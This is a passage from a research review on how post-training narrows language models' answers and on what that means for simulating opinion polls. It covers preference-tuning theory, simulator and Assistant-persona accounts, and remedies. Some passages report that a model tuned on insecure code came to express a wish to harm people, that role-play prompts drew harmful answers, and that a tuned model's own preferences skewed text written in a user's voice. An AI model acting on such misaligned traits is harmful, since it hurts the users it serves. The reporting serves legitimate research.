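The rewards come from raters' choices between pairs of answers. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the share of raters who prefer A to B is exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))). If 60 percent prefer A, exp(r(A)) is 1.5 times exp(r(B)). If the base model gives both answers the same probability, then with b = 1 the tuned model's odds for A are 1.5 to 1, and A gets 60 percent. With b = 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1, and A gets 98.3 percent.

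Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) state the general result as Proposition 3.1 of *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. If a share p of raters prefers an answer, the best policy gives that answer a probability proportional to P₀ × p^(1/b). In the example, the ratio of 0.6¹⁰ to 0.4¹⁰ is again about 58. They report that developers usually set b between 0.01 and 0.1, so tuning raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows the result when the base model gives the answers equal probability.

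| Raters who prefer A | A's probability, b = 1 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 55% | 55% | 88.2% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

With more than two answers, p becomes the share of raters who like an answer best. Say raters split 40/30/20/10 over four options, and the base model gives each option equal probability. After tuning with b = 0.1, the model would give the first option about 95 percent, the second 5 percent, and the other two almost nothing.

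Even at b = 1, the tuned model reproduces the raters' split only if the base model gives both answers equal probability. If the base model gives A 60 percent, and 60 percent of raters prefer A, the tuned model gives A 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69 percent. So if a base model simulated the public perfectly, tuning it on ratings from a perfectly representative sample of the public would make it less accurate.

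### What the proof assumes

The proposition describes the best possible policy, which a real training run may fall well short of. The proof also assumes that the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly. For more than two answers, it requires a consistent reward for each one, which is impossible if the group as a whole prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. DPO has the same theoretical optimum, with the same caveats.

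The starting point P₀ is usually a model that developers have already trained on example answers, not the base model. The penalty keeps the model close to P₀, so if the earlier training narrowed the spread of answers, the penalty does nothing to restore it.

A bigger gap for opinion research is that raters compare an assistant's replies rather than vote on policies. Liberals and conservatives might both prefer a balanced summary of gun control to a blunt "yes". The formula would then predict a model that nearly always gives the balanced summary. To explain near-certain answers to a poll question, we must also assume that the narrowing carries over to prompts and personas the raters never saw. This assumption is plausible, but the proof doesn't cover it.

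Researchers also disagree about what causes the loss of diversity. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, because a single number controls both how varied the answers are and how closely the model follows its starting point. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it instead to maximizing average reward, and describes the penalty as opposing the collapse. The formula fits the second explanation better, since a larger b always moves the answers back towards the starting model. On both accounts, the usual penalties are too weak to preserve a minority's share.

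Slocum and colleagues found that a model trained with DPO was more overconfident on two multiple-choice benchmarks than the model it started from. The overconfidence fell when they gave variety its own weight in training, a method they call soft preference learning. These results make it likely that the training objective itself contributes to the loss of spread, though the benchmarks used factual questions, not poll questions.

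Amplifying the majority view is sometimes useful. Raters disagree on 37 percent of comparisons in the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used for some of their training, and much of this disagreement is thought to be random error. Amplifying the majority view reduces that error, much as a vote among several doctors can correct one doctor's mistake. But the training objective treats minority opinions the same way as careless ratings.

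### Raters may prefer typical text

A model could lose its spread of answers even if raters had no preference about their substance. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to prefer familiar, predictable text, and that this "typicality bias" determines which answer they choose when several are equally good.

They looked for it in HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether the response to which a base model assigned a higher probability was also rated more helpful. They modeled the reward as a response's true quality plus α times the log of its probability under the base model. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

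Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

P(a) ∝ P₀(a)^(1 + α/b) × exp(true quality/b)

When the answers are equally good, the last factor cancels out, leaving the base model's probabilities raised to a power above 1. With α = 0.57 and b = 0.1, the power is 6.7, which would turn a 40/30/20/10 split into about 87/13/1/0.

These figures are only illustrative. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the probability of the whole response, so their estimate can't be used in it directly for long answers.

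Equally correct responses can also differ in quality. A clearer or better-organized response may be both more helpful and more probable under a base model, so part of α could reflect reasonable judgment by the raters. The evidence shows that ratings and typicality are correlated, but it is still a conjecture that typicality bias causes a large part of mode collapse.

Typicality bias would push a simulated poll toward the answer most common in the base model's training text, while majority amplification would push it toward the answer most common among raters, even if few people on the internet hold it. On a question where those answers differ, comparing the base model, the raters and the tuned model could show which effect is stronger.

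### Asking for several answers and their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, requires no retraining. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke, and then picks from the five. A collapsed model always gives something close to its most probable reply, which is a stereotypical joke if the prompt asks for a single joke, but a distribution of jokes if the prompt asks for a distribution.

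Verbalized sampling made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. In simulated conversations where one participant tries to persuade another to donate to charity, it also brought the donations closer to those in real human conversations. GPT-4.1 with this method matched a small model that the researchers had trained on those human conversations.

In verbalized sampling, the model is asked for several answers and their probabilities. The probabilities may matter less than the request for several answers. Human judges rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 for requests for one joke, 2.93 for requests for five, and 3.01 for verbalized sampling. Adding probabilities increased variety more for poems and stories.

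*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no clear advantage for verbalized sampling over simply asking for all the answers. On simple questions, with up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8 percent with the plain request and 77.6 percent with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. Much of this difference came from where the instruction appeared. When both versions were in the system prompt, coverage was 76.3 percent with the plain request and 77.6 percent with verbalized sampling.

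For polls, verbalized sampling is much the same as asking for an estimate. On Jang and colleagues' 100 OpinionQA questions, it had an error of 0.23, compared with 0.22 for their own description prompt.

Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities for naming a US state closely followed how often each state's name appears in a large collection of training text. This supports the idea that information from pretraining survives tuning. But a state's share of mentions isn't its share of the population, and how often an opinion appears in text likewise isn't a measure of how many people hold it.

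Asking a model for a distribution of answers would work around the collapse whatever its cause, so the method's success doesn't confirm that typicality bias caused it.

### Example answers also narrow the output

Models lose some of their variety before preference tuning, so that stage can't be the whole explanation. The public description of Mistral 7B v0.3's tuning mentions only example answers, not RLHF, yet the model's error in Jang and colleagues' test more than doubled after tuning.

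Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through two complete tuning pipelines. One produces the Think version, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and the other produces the Instruct version, which answers directly. For each prompt in 15 sets of tasks, they collected 16 answers and measured the average distance between the answers' sentence embeddings. The table compares their results with those of the other two studies. Zhang and colleagues' figures are for poems by Tulu 3, a tuned series built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

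| After this stage | OLMo 2 7B: sampling error | Tulu 3 70B: diversity of poems | Olmo 3 7B Think: share of base diversity | Olmo 3 7B Instruct: share of base diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 | 45.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Example answers | 0.321 | 20.8% | 38% | 62% |
| DPO | 0.411 | 10.8% | 34% | 39% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.442 | – | 38% | 34% |

In all four columns, training on example answers alone caused a substantial loss of variety. In Tulu 3 and both versions of Olmo 3, this stage removed more variety than DPO did.

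Training on example answers can narrow a model's spread of answers even though it rewards the model for matching the spread of its training text, because the examples may all be alike. The examples for the Think version came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Those for the Instruct version came from a wider range of sources, and that version lost much less of its spread at the same stage.

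Karouzos and colleagues suspect that the number of sources explains the difference. Their comparison doesn't settle this, because the developers made the Instruct version by further training the Think version after its example stage, and the two sets of examples also differ in content and format. But the additional training restored a median of 40 percent of the lost diversity, so the loss is partly reversible.

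The teachers in this case were tuned models themselves. A model trained only on example answers may therefore inherit the effects of preference tuning if the model that wrote the examples had been through it. RLHF could thus be an indirect cause even in a model that had no RLHF stage.

DPO also seems to remove more diversity when more remains. It removed 23 percent of the base model's diversity in the Instruct version but only 4 percent in the Think version, which was already narrow. Both ended up with slightly more than a third of the original diversity. A stage that removes little diversity in one pipeline may therefore cause most of the loss in another, so findings about a single model don't establish a general ranking of methods.

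Reasoning before answering doesn't cause the loss of diversity. When Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the Think version's reasoning, its accuracy fell on many tasks, but its diversity didn't recover. This agrees with the experiments in which Jang and colleagues changed only the parameters.

### Shown and suspected causes

The experiments show that instruction tuning narrows a model's answers even without preference tuning. Preference tuning probably adds to the narrowing, given the drops after DPO and Liu and colleagues' finding that models trained with DPO or RLHF produced less varied statements than those trained on example answers alone.

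It is less clear which features of each stage cause the loss. Majority amplification follows from the usual objective, but nobody has measured how much of the collapse on opinion questions it explains. Correlations support both narrow example data and typicality bias as causes. To test the effect of narrow example data properly, a developer would have to train copies of one base model on examples that differ only in how many sources they come from. Karouzos and colleagues recommend experiments of this kind.

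One result from Karouzos and colleagues appears to contradict the theory. They also tested RL-Zero, a set of models that the developers trained from the Olmo 3 base model using only reinforcement learning. Like the final stage of the other pipelines, this training had no KL penalty. The formula predicts that without a penalty, all the probability will end up on the highest-scoring answers, but these models kept 93 percent of the base model's diversity on average.

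The findings probably don't conflict. When a rule gives every correct solution the same reward, the objective doesn't favor one correct solution over another. The training also changed these models only slightly. They solved 50 to 61 percent of grade-school math problems on the first attempt, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for the Think version. The result shows that reinforcement learning needn't destroy variety, but it is weak evidence about the effect of training with a reward model that scores one opinion above another.

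### Lost errors or lost opinions?

Some of the variety that tuning removes is worthless. A base model that gets a problem wrong in ten different ways looks more diverse than a tuned model that always gets it right. To account for this, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only. On one coding benchmark, less than 10 percent of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. In math, 57 to 64 percent remained, and on a test of following precise instructions, 83 percent did.

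This calculation isn't possible for opinion questions, because they have no correct answers to select. But a base model's replies can be incoherent or off topic, and these count as diversity in any measure based on embeddings. The loss of diversity among usable opinions may therefore be smaller than the total loss of diversity.

The Think version lost 78 percent of the base model's diversity on PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested questions of value. This was one of its largest losses on any task. However, a classifier that checks whether one text contradicts another found more contradiction than agreement among the Think version's replies. For the Instruct version, the balance had shifted towards agreement. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether the Think version's contradictions reflect a real range of positions or inconsistency, and their measures don't show which views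 disappeared.

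## Does assistant training turn a simulator into one character?

Users of AI forums were discussing the narrowness of tuned models in 2022, before most of the experiments on it. Many came to explain it as a change in what the model is, from a base model that can produce countless characters to an assistant model that plays only one. If they are right, a survey simulated with a tuned model has a single respondent, the Assistant, imitating everyone else.

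### Simulators and their characters

The theory comes from *Simulators* (2022), an essay by a researcher who used the name janus and worked at the AI company Conjecture. People who worried about advanced AI had mostly imagined agents that pursue goals or oracles that answer questions. GPT-3 fit neither description, so janus proposed the term "simulator" for a model trained only to predict text, and "simulacra" for the characters in the text it produces.

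janus's essay compares the model to the laws of physics. They govern everything a student does in an exam, but a wrong answer doesn't show that the laws of physics don't know the material. Similarly, one network can produce a character who supports a law and another who opposes it, and stop simulating both when the scene ends. janus's "prediction orthogonality thesis" holds that a predictive model can simulate agents with any goals.

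The theory also explains why a base model's answers vary. A prompt that introduces "a voter" leaves the voter's age, job and politics open. The model fills in these details as it generates text, differently in each run. The variation comes from uncertainty about who is speaking, which is roughly what silicon sampling needs.

But the word "simulator" may be too strong, because a model can predict text without re-enacting the process that produced it. Sometimes it has to. For example, a web page might print a scrambled code before the password it was made from. The writer started with the password, but the model has to predict the code first, so it can't follow the writer's steps in order. A bigger limitation for polls is that the theory concerns which characters a model can produce, while a poll depends on how often each one appears.

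*Simulators* left open what RLHF would do to such a model. Scott Alexander wrote in his January 2023 blog post *Janus' Simulators* that a model punished for simulating bad characters now "only ever simulates one character, the HHH Assistant" (quoted in course slides by Lambert). HHH stands for helpful, honest and harmless.

### "Are bugs real?"

The observations behind the claim come mostly from a second post by janus, *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), which compared davinci with text-davinci-002, a tuned OpenAI model. When janus asked whether bugs are real, davinci's replies varied widely, while text-davinci-002 repeatedly replied that there is no one answer to this question. The tuned model often gave the next token a probability above 99 percent.

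At first, janus suspected that the model had overlearned a tactful reply to controversial questions, but its fiction was repetitive too. When janus asked for stories in the style of the forum 4chan about a lawyer hired by a Google chatbot, the narrator left in run after run. OpenAI probably didn't train the model on many stories like this, so the narrowness seemed to have spread beyond the training examples.

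The contrast was clearest when the models were asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100. Davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. On other prompts, text-davinci-002's top choice was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of about 10 to 70 percent.

People are bad at inventing random numbers, so a good simulation of a person might also favor certain numbers. To rule this out, janus wrote prompts in which a fair die produced the number and the speaker only reported it. Text-davinci-002 still strongly favored one number, usually the highest. The exception was a prompt that imitated a Python session, where the model's probabilities were fairly even, more so than davinci's. Most of this improvement disappeared when janus put the same code inside a chat.

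janus also edited the model's replies partway through and let it continue. In one test, janus inserted a remark about people who naively take shadows for substance. The model worked the remark in and then ended with exactly the same sentence as before, that it is up to the individual to decide whether bugs are real. janus called such endings attractors and found none in davinci, even at low temperatures. Some edits did break the pattern, and the model then took a different line just as confidently.

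Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little. At 1.9, the replies stayed close to the usual answer at first but soon became incoherent. janus took this as evidence that tuning had done more than lower the effective temperature.

The post says that text-davinci-002 looked more like a goal-directed agent than a simulator in these cases, and that the significance was unknown. It doesn't claim that an Assistant character caused this behavior.

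### A correction and a reply

janus's original title blamed RLHF. Several credible sources then told janus that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF to train text-davinci-002, and janus added a correction at the top of the post. For months, janus had discussed the model's odd behavior "due to RLHF" with dozens of people, and nobody had objected. The observations stand, but they don't show what caused the collapse.

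*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply also from Conjecture, describes text-davinci-002 as a model that OpenAI trained on highly rated sample answers. It compares this model with text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, and with code-davinci-002, the base model of both. Text-davinci-003 did not show the preference for 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, two of them from janus's post, the base model didn't consistently have the highest entropy.

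The reply is right that one model's favorite number is poor evidence about RLHF, but its own evidence is also weak. The two new prompts imitated a Python session and a command line, and janus had already found that text-davinci-002 chose fairly evenly among numbers in a Python session. OpenAI's interface also didn't return the probabilities of all the numbers, so the reply gives only bounds on the entropies.

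The reply also reran the 4chan story on davinci, and the narrator left in six of ten completions. But this test used a temperature of 0.3, which narrows any model's output. At that setting, a word with a 50 percent probability, competing with five others at 10 percent each, would come up about 98 percent of the time. Davinci also isn't the base model of text-davinci-002, a problem that affects janus's comparisons too.

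One commenter objected that the entropy of single tokens can miss a loss of variety across whole texts. In a known example, every story by an RLHF model ended in a wedding party. The model could still be uncertain about each next word along the way, so its token entropy would look normal. The commenter suggested comparing the embeddings of whole texts instead. The person who replied had tried this but gave up when similar completions had embeddings that were far apart. Karouzos and colleagues later used embeddings at scale and found large losses of variety.

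The poll results also count against the general conclusion that RLHF doesn't cause collapse. Text-davinci-003 did not particularly favor the number 97, but it gave near-certain answers to most of Santurkar and colleagues' questions, so a model can apparently collapse on one kind of question and not on another. The later experiments on training stages support the narrower point that RLHF isn't necessary for collapse, since training on example answers already narrows a model's output.

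### How the Assistant became a character

Later accounts paid more attention to the character. Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that role play and simulation are useful ways to understand a language model's behavior. *the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025) is about where the Assistant comes from. Before chatbots existed, no text recorded how a helpful AI assistant behaves. Developers specified the character only loosely, so the model had to fill in the rest, partly from what people wrote about earlier chatbots.

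In the comments on *the void*, nostalgebraist writes that most of the Assistant's noticeable qualities either were chosen by people, perhaps thoughtlessly, or arose as models filled in details that nobody had specified. A chatbot's default opinions could have arisen in the same two ways, so some of them may not reflect any politics the developers wanted.

If the Assistant is a loosely specified character, though, the model's answers should vary, as they do when it simulates a voter described in little detail. nostalgebraist complains that whether a chatbot refuses a request can differ from run to run. The theory explains narrow answers only if tuning also makes the model assign high probability to one answer for that character.

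Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) turn these ideas into something closer to a testable theory in *The Persona Selection Model*. The three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they credit Andreas, janus and nostalgebraist, among others. In their theory, a model learns to simulate many personas during pretraining. Further training then refines its idea of one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that persona.

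The best argument that assistant training turns a simulator into one character comes from how training generalizes. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to programming requests, it also began to express a wish to harm people. The two behaviors have little in common except that the same sort of person might do both. Training no longer had this effect when users in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, because complying with a request isn't a sign of malice. A change that only narrowed the model's probabilities wouldn't produce this pattern.

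Marks and colleagues give an example suggesting that the other personas remain after assistant training. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a plain-text request for a poem about cats, without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of a programming notebook instead of writing a poem, much as a base model might.

### The Assistant Axis

If the Assistant is one persona among many, its position relative to the others should be visible in a model's internal state. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues tested this with three tuned models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, in *The Assistant Axis* (2026).

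Lu and colleagues had each model play 275 roles, from professions such as accountant to ghosts and swarms. Each role had five instructions and 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies per role. Another model judged whether each reply was fully in character, in character while still admitting to being an AI, or out of character. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations in a middle layer over the in-character replies to get a vector for each role. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these vectors differed most.

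The leading direction was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 between the models' role scores. Bards, ghosts and hermits were towards one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were towards the other. When a model answered as itself, its score was 0.03 from the consultants' end, on a scale from 0 to 1 that covers all the roles. On the next nine directions, its score was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end.

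Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the model's average state when it answers as itself, minus its average state when it fully plays a role. They found that this axis was close to the leading direction. To test whether it has a causal effect, they added a multiple of it to the models' activations at every token.

- **Away from the Assistant.** They chose 50 roles that the models normally play while still calling themselves an AI. Told to be an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally named the laboratory that developed it. After a moderate push, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. A stronger push made Llama and Gemma speak like mystics.
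- **Towards the Assistant.** Instructions to play a harmful character normally got a harmful answer 65.3 to 88.5 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent for the same questions without a character. Pushing the models towards the Assistant made these answers much rarer, usually without a refusal. Llama, playing an eco-extremist, recommended boycotts instead of sabotage.

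The eco-extremist result is the most relevant to surveys. The model kept the role but gave it milder opinions, as one would expect if the Assistant's traits can mix with those of a character it plays. But the researchers produced this mixture artificially, by steering the models, and didn't ask the steered models any poll questions.

The axis seems to exist before assistant training. When Lu and colleagues ran the tuned Gemma's replies through its base version, they found nearly identical directions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both versions were processing the same text, and any model that processes text well would distinguish a ghost from a consultant. In a more convincing test, they steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along the axis as the models completed sentences such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants,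 and fewer people with a religious purpose. The Assistant therefore appears to draw on helpful human characters that the base model could already represent.

### Two explanations of narrow answers

Grief-Albert and colleagues' results fit either the forum theory or a simple loss of randomness. The two explanations are easier to compare when each is stated precisely.

According to the sharpening hypothesis, tuning raises the base model's probabilities to some power k and rescales them to add up to one, with no character involved. With k = 3, a 40/30/20/10 split becomes 64/27/8/1. The order of the options stays the same, and a temperature of 3 restores the original split exactly.

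Under the single-actor hypothesis, the Assistant plays every respondent, and its own views affect the answers it gives. A simple way to represent this is to multiply the odds of the answers it favors by a constant. The next table shows the effect of each change on a yes-or-no question where the base model matches the public. The Assistant favors "yes", which doubles the odds of that answer.

| | Democrats saying yes | Republicans saying yes | Gap | Everyone |
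|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 50% |
| Sharpening only (k = 3) | 77% | 23% | 54 points | 50% |
| Pull only (odds doubled) | 75% | 57% | 18 points | 66% |
| Both | 87% | 37% | 50 points | 62% |

The sharpening hypothesis predicts a wider gap with the same average, while the pull hypothesis predicts a shifted average and a slightly narrower gap.

| | Single actor | Sharpening only |
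|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | The favorites are the Assistant's, whoever is speaking | The favorite is the base model's likeliest number, and a higher temperature restores the spread |
| Group differences | All groups move towards the Assistant's views | Gaps grow on divided questions and shrink where most people agree |
| Drift in conversation | Personas slide back towards the Assistant's views | Each persona keeps to its own likeliest position |
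| Internal states | The Assistant remains active during role play | Personas look as they did in the base model |

### Random numbers and coin flips

Results on random numbers count against the strict form of sharpening. The order in which text-davinci-002 preferred numbers was largely unrelated to davinci's order, though davinci is not its real base model, so the comparison is imperfect. Raising the temperature also failed to restore the spread. In Jang and colleagues' tests, the temperature GPT-4o needed varied widely between targets, so no single power k could describe the change in its probabilities.

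These results don't much support the single-actor account either. An honest Assistant has no obvious reason to misreport a fair die, or to change its favorite number when the prompt is reworded. GPT-4o also collapsed when Jang and colleagues had it choose between letters, so some narrowing clearly happens even when the Assistant has no opinion to express.

The Python session suggests an answer in between. If narrowing depends on the presence of the Assistant, it should weaken when the text no longer looks like a conversation with an assistant, and for text-davinci-002 it did. But in Jang and colleagues' tests, the chat format accounted for only about a quarter of the tuned Qwen2.5's extra error, so the format probably isn't the main cause, at least in that model.

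The best evidence that the Assistant affects other speakers comes from a coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues. They wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to decide which of two tasks to give Claude Sonnet 4.5. Heads meant a harmless probability problem, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The message stopped just before the result. When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent.

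The researchers repeated this with 50 combinations of tasks, swapping which side of the coin meant which task, so a bias toward the word "heads" can't explain the result. The tuned model consistently gave a higher probability to the outcome that Claude would prefer, while its base model gave each outcome about 50 percent. Sharpening can't produce this difference, because raising two equal probabilities to the same power leaves them equal. The words were the user's, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text in someone else's voice.

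This doesn't prove that the Assistant was playing the user. Marks and colleagues mention another possibility, "persona leakage", in which tuning strengthens the Assistant's traits in everything the model writes, perhaps including every other persona. The model would then still simulate the user directly, but as a user slightly more like Claude. The tasks were also extreme, and a strong tendency to avoid writing about poisoned water doesn't imply that views on income tax leak as much.

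### Group differences

Sharpening better explains the errors in group differences. It predicts that tuned models will exaggerate the gap between groups on divided questions and understate it where both groups mostly agree, and studies have found both kinds of error.

A single actor could also produce exaggerated gaps if the Assistant plays Republicans as caricatures. This is quite plausible, since Wang and colleagues found that models often describe a group the way outsiders would. But if the single-actor hypothesis allows answers to move either towards the Assistant's views or away from them through caricature, it is consistent with almost any gap. Sharpening makes a riskier prediction, so it is better supported when that prediction comes true.

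Sharpening less easily explains the text that tuned models add around their answers. In Lyman and colleagues' tests, tuned models often moralized about the opinion they were supposed to express, while base models almost never did. Sharpening tends to make rare replies rarer, so it would be expected to make moralizing less common. When a model speaking as a partisan breaks off to comment as an AI assistant, that is fairly direct evidence of the Assistant character.

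### Drift

A pull towards the Assistant's views would make personas drift, as Taubenfeld and colleagues' simulated Republicans and Chuang and colleagues' simulated skeptics both did. Strict sharpening should make each persona more stubborn, so it seems to predict neither result.

However, sharpening can look like a pull toward the Assistant if the base model already leans the same way. Suppose a base model speaking as a Republican gives the liberal answer 55 percent of the time, while real Republicans give it 40 percent of the time. With k = 3, sharpening alone would raise the tuned model's rate to 65 percent. This is plausible, since Grief-Albert and colleagues found that base models matched Democrats better than Republicans. Running Taubenfeld and colleagues' debates on base models would help separate the two explanations.

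Lu and colleagues observed drift in both directions inside the models. In simulated conversations about coding and writing, the models stayed near the Assistant's end of the axis, but they moved away from it when the user confided emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variance in a model's position.

In another conversation, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play a broker of illegal stock tips, and it moved far from the Assistant. It stayed there while answering questions about the character's background, but requests for practical explanations moved it back toward the Assistant without anyone telling it to stop playing the broker. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

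A multiple-choice survey question looks more like a practical task than a personal confession. If Lu and colleagues' finding extends to surveys, the question itself may pull a model back towards the Assistant, however detailed the backstory, and an interview transcript would do so less. This is speculation, since they tested neither format, but it would fit the advantage of interview prompts and the suspicion that numerical ratings bring out a model's default views.

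### Internal states

If the model always played other roles as the Assistant, the Assistant's representation should remain active in every role. Something like this happens with ordinary professions. Without steering, Qwen called itself a language model while playing an economist, and steering it away from the Assistant stopped this. Bards and ghosts were much further from the Assistant, so the models do seem to stop playing the Assistant when a role is different enough.

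Part of this result follows from how Lu and colleagues define the axis. They subtract the average of full role play from the default state, so full role play has to score lower on average. A low score shows that the model no longer resembles its default self, but the Assistant could still be present in some other form, as an actor is present behind a part. Lu and colleagues also doubt that one straight line captures everything about the Assistant.

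The internal evidence is also about averages. Lu and colleagues computed each role's vector by averaging over all its replies, which removes the variation between replies that a poll depends on. Two models could have identical role vectors even if one gives varied opinions within each role and the other gives only one opinion per role. So the similarity between base and tuned models on these directions is no evidence that tuning preserved the spread of opinion.

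Pushing a model along the axis while it answers a survey would be a better test. If the single-actor hypothesis is right, pushing the model away from the Assistant while it simulates Republicans should bring its average answer closer to that of real Republicans and restore some disagreement among the simulated ones. If sharpening is the cause, the answers should vary about as little as before.

On present evidence, neither hypothesis alone explains all the results. Some form of sharpening is needed to explain the collapse on arbitrary letters and numbers, and it explains the exaggerated gaps more simply. The coin flips and the moralizing require some influence from the Assistant. Leakage combined with uneven sharpening would explain most of the results without assuming an actor behind every role, and the mathematics of preference tuning allows for both effects. But a theory with two adjustable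 parts can fit many different results, and nobody has measured both parts on the same set of poll questions.

### Characters that are lost and characters that rarely appear

Alexander's "only ever" is too strong. An instruction to play a harmful character succeeded most of the time in all three of Lu and colleagues' models, which no prompt could do if tuning had erased the other characters. A push of the right size produced an economist from São Paulo, and plain text without chat formatting produced a programming notebook. A later defense of janus's work, *preface to simulacra and simulators*, more carefully describes the chatbot persona as the model's default identity.

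janus's own data also suggest that much survives. Among the tokens that text-davinci-002 almost never chose, the likeliest were usually still reasonable words. Their probabilities had shrunk to nearly zero, but the model hadn't mixed them up with nonsense.

This distinction matters a great deal for a single character, because a researcher can recover the character with the right prompt. A poll also needs the proportions. janus points out that the relative sizes of a model's probabilities carry information, and that reversing the change would require already knowing what the probabilities should be. Suppose a base model speaking for a group answers 60/40 on one question and 90/10 on another, and its tuned version gives the majority answer more than 99.9 percent of the time on both. A prompt can still produce a character who argues for the minority view, but a pollster who runs the tuned model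 a thousand times has almost no way to tell which of the two minorities is larger.

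## How can the range of opinion be kept or restored?

A remedy for narrow answers can lower a model's error without adding any information about opinion. Suppose people split 40/30/20/10 across four options and a tuned model always gives the first answer, so its total variation distance from the human split is 0.6. If a researcher replaces half of the model's answers with random picks from the four options, the model's split becomes 62.5/12.5/12.5/12.5 and the distance falls to 0.25. Such noise would also shrink the differences between groups and weaken the links between a person's answers to different questions, so those differences and links are better signs of whether a remedy has restored real disagreement.

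### Life stories written by base models

The most direct remedy is to use a base model and give it a better persona. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, had base models write the respondents' life stories as well as answer for them. Their method, Anthology, has four steps:

1. A base model continues a text that begins with the request "Tell me about yourself." The researchers kept the wording plain because academic language would bias the stories towards highly educated people. They published about 10,000 stories. In one, a person in their sixties recalls going to school hungry while their mother bought roses.
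2. The stories often leave out age, income or education. The researchers therefore put demographic questions to the model after each story, several times each, to estimate how probable each trait is.
3. They match every real survey participant to a story. A story's score for a participant is the product of the probabilities of that person's traits. If a story implies a woman with probability 0.9, an age over 65 with 0.5 and a low income with 0.4, its score for a poor woman over 65 is 0.18. One version of the matching uses each story only once. The "greedy" version gives every participant the best story, even if someone else already has it.
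4. They add the participant's traits to the story and ask the survey questions in order, keeping the earlier answers in the prompt.

Moon and colleagues tested this on six to eight questions from each of three Pew polls. They compared the life stories with two short descriptions of the respondent: a template biography and a list of demographic questions with answers. The table gives average Wasserstein distances, with greedy matching for the life stories. The last row compares random halves of the human sample.

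| | Food and medicine, 2016 | Political types, 2021 | AI and human enhancement, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, better short description | 0.238 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B, life stories | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, better short description | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, life stories | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

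Life stories reduced Llama's error by 3 to 10 percent. With Mixtral, they helped on one poll and did clearly worse on the other two. The paper's abstract claims improvements of up to 18 percent in matching human answers and 27 percent in consistency, but in the results these figures are the difference between greedy and random matching. They show that a story should fit the person, not that using stories improves results. With random matching, Llama's distance on the 2016 poll was 0.270, worse than with either short description.

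The extra detail in the life stories seems to add more than random variation. Moon and colleagues calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly answers to related questions are correlated and is close to zero for random answers. Alpha ranged from 0.65 to 0.74 for Llama with life stories and from 0.64 to 0.83 for people. But the short descriptions produced similar values, and keeping earlier answers in the prompt encourages consistency regardless of the persona.

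Moon and colleagues call tuned models completely unsuitable for this method. In their experience, such models write short, evasive stories, and even when given a good story they choose only positive and helpful actions. Their claim is plausible, but the main comparison includes only base models, so its figures don't show how much of the method's accuracy comes from using a base model.

Later versions keep the base models and lengthen the stories. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) replaces the single request with an interview of many questions and uses a language model to check the result for consistency. *Anamnesis* (2026) makes the whole procedure available through one interface, with interview questions taken from the American Voices Project.

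### Training on survey results

A developer can also train a model on opinion distributions. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, assembled SubPOP, a dataset of about 70,000 pairs that match 3,362 survey questions with the answers of different groups. Each training prompt names a group and asks a question with lettered options. Training adjusts the model's probabilities for the letters towards the distribution of the group's real answers.

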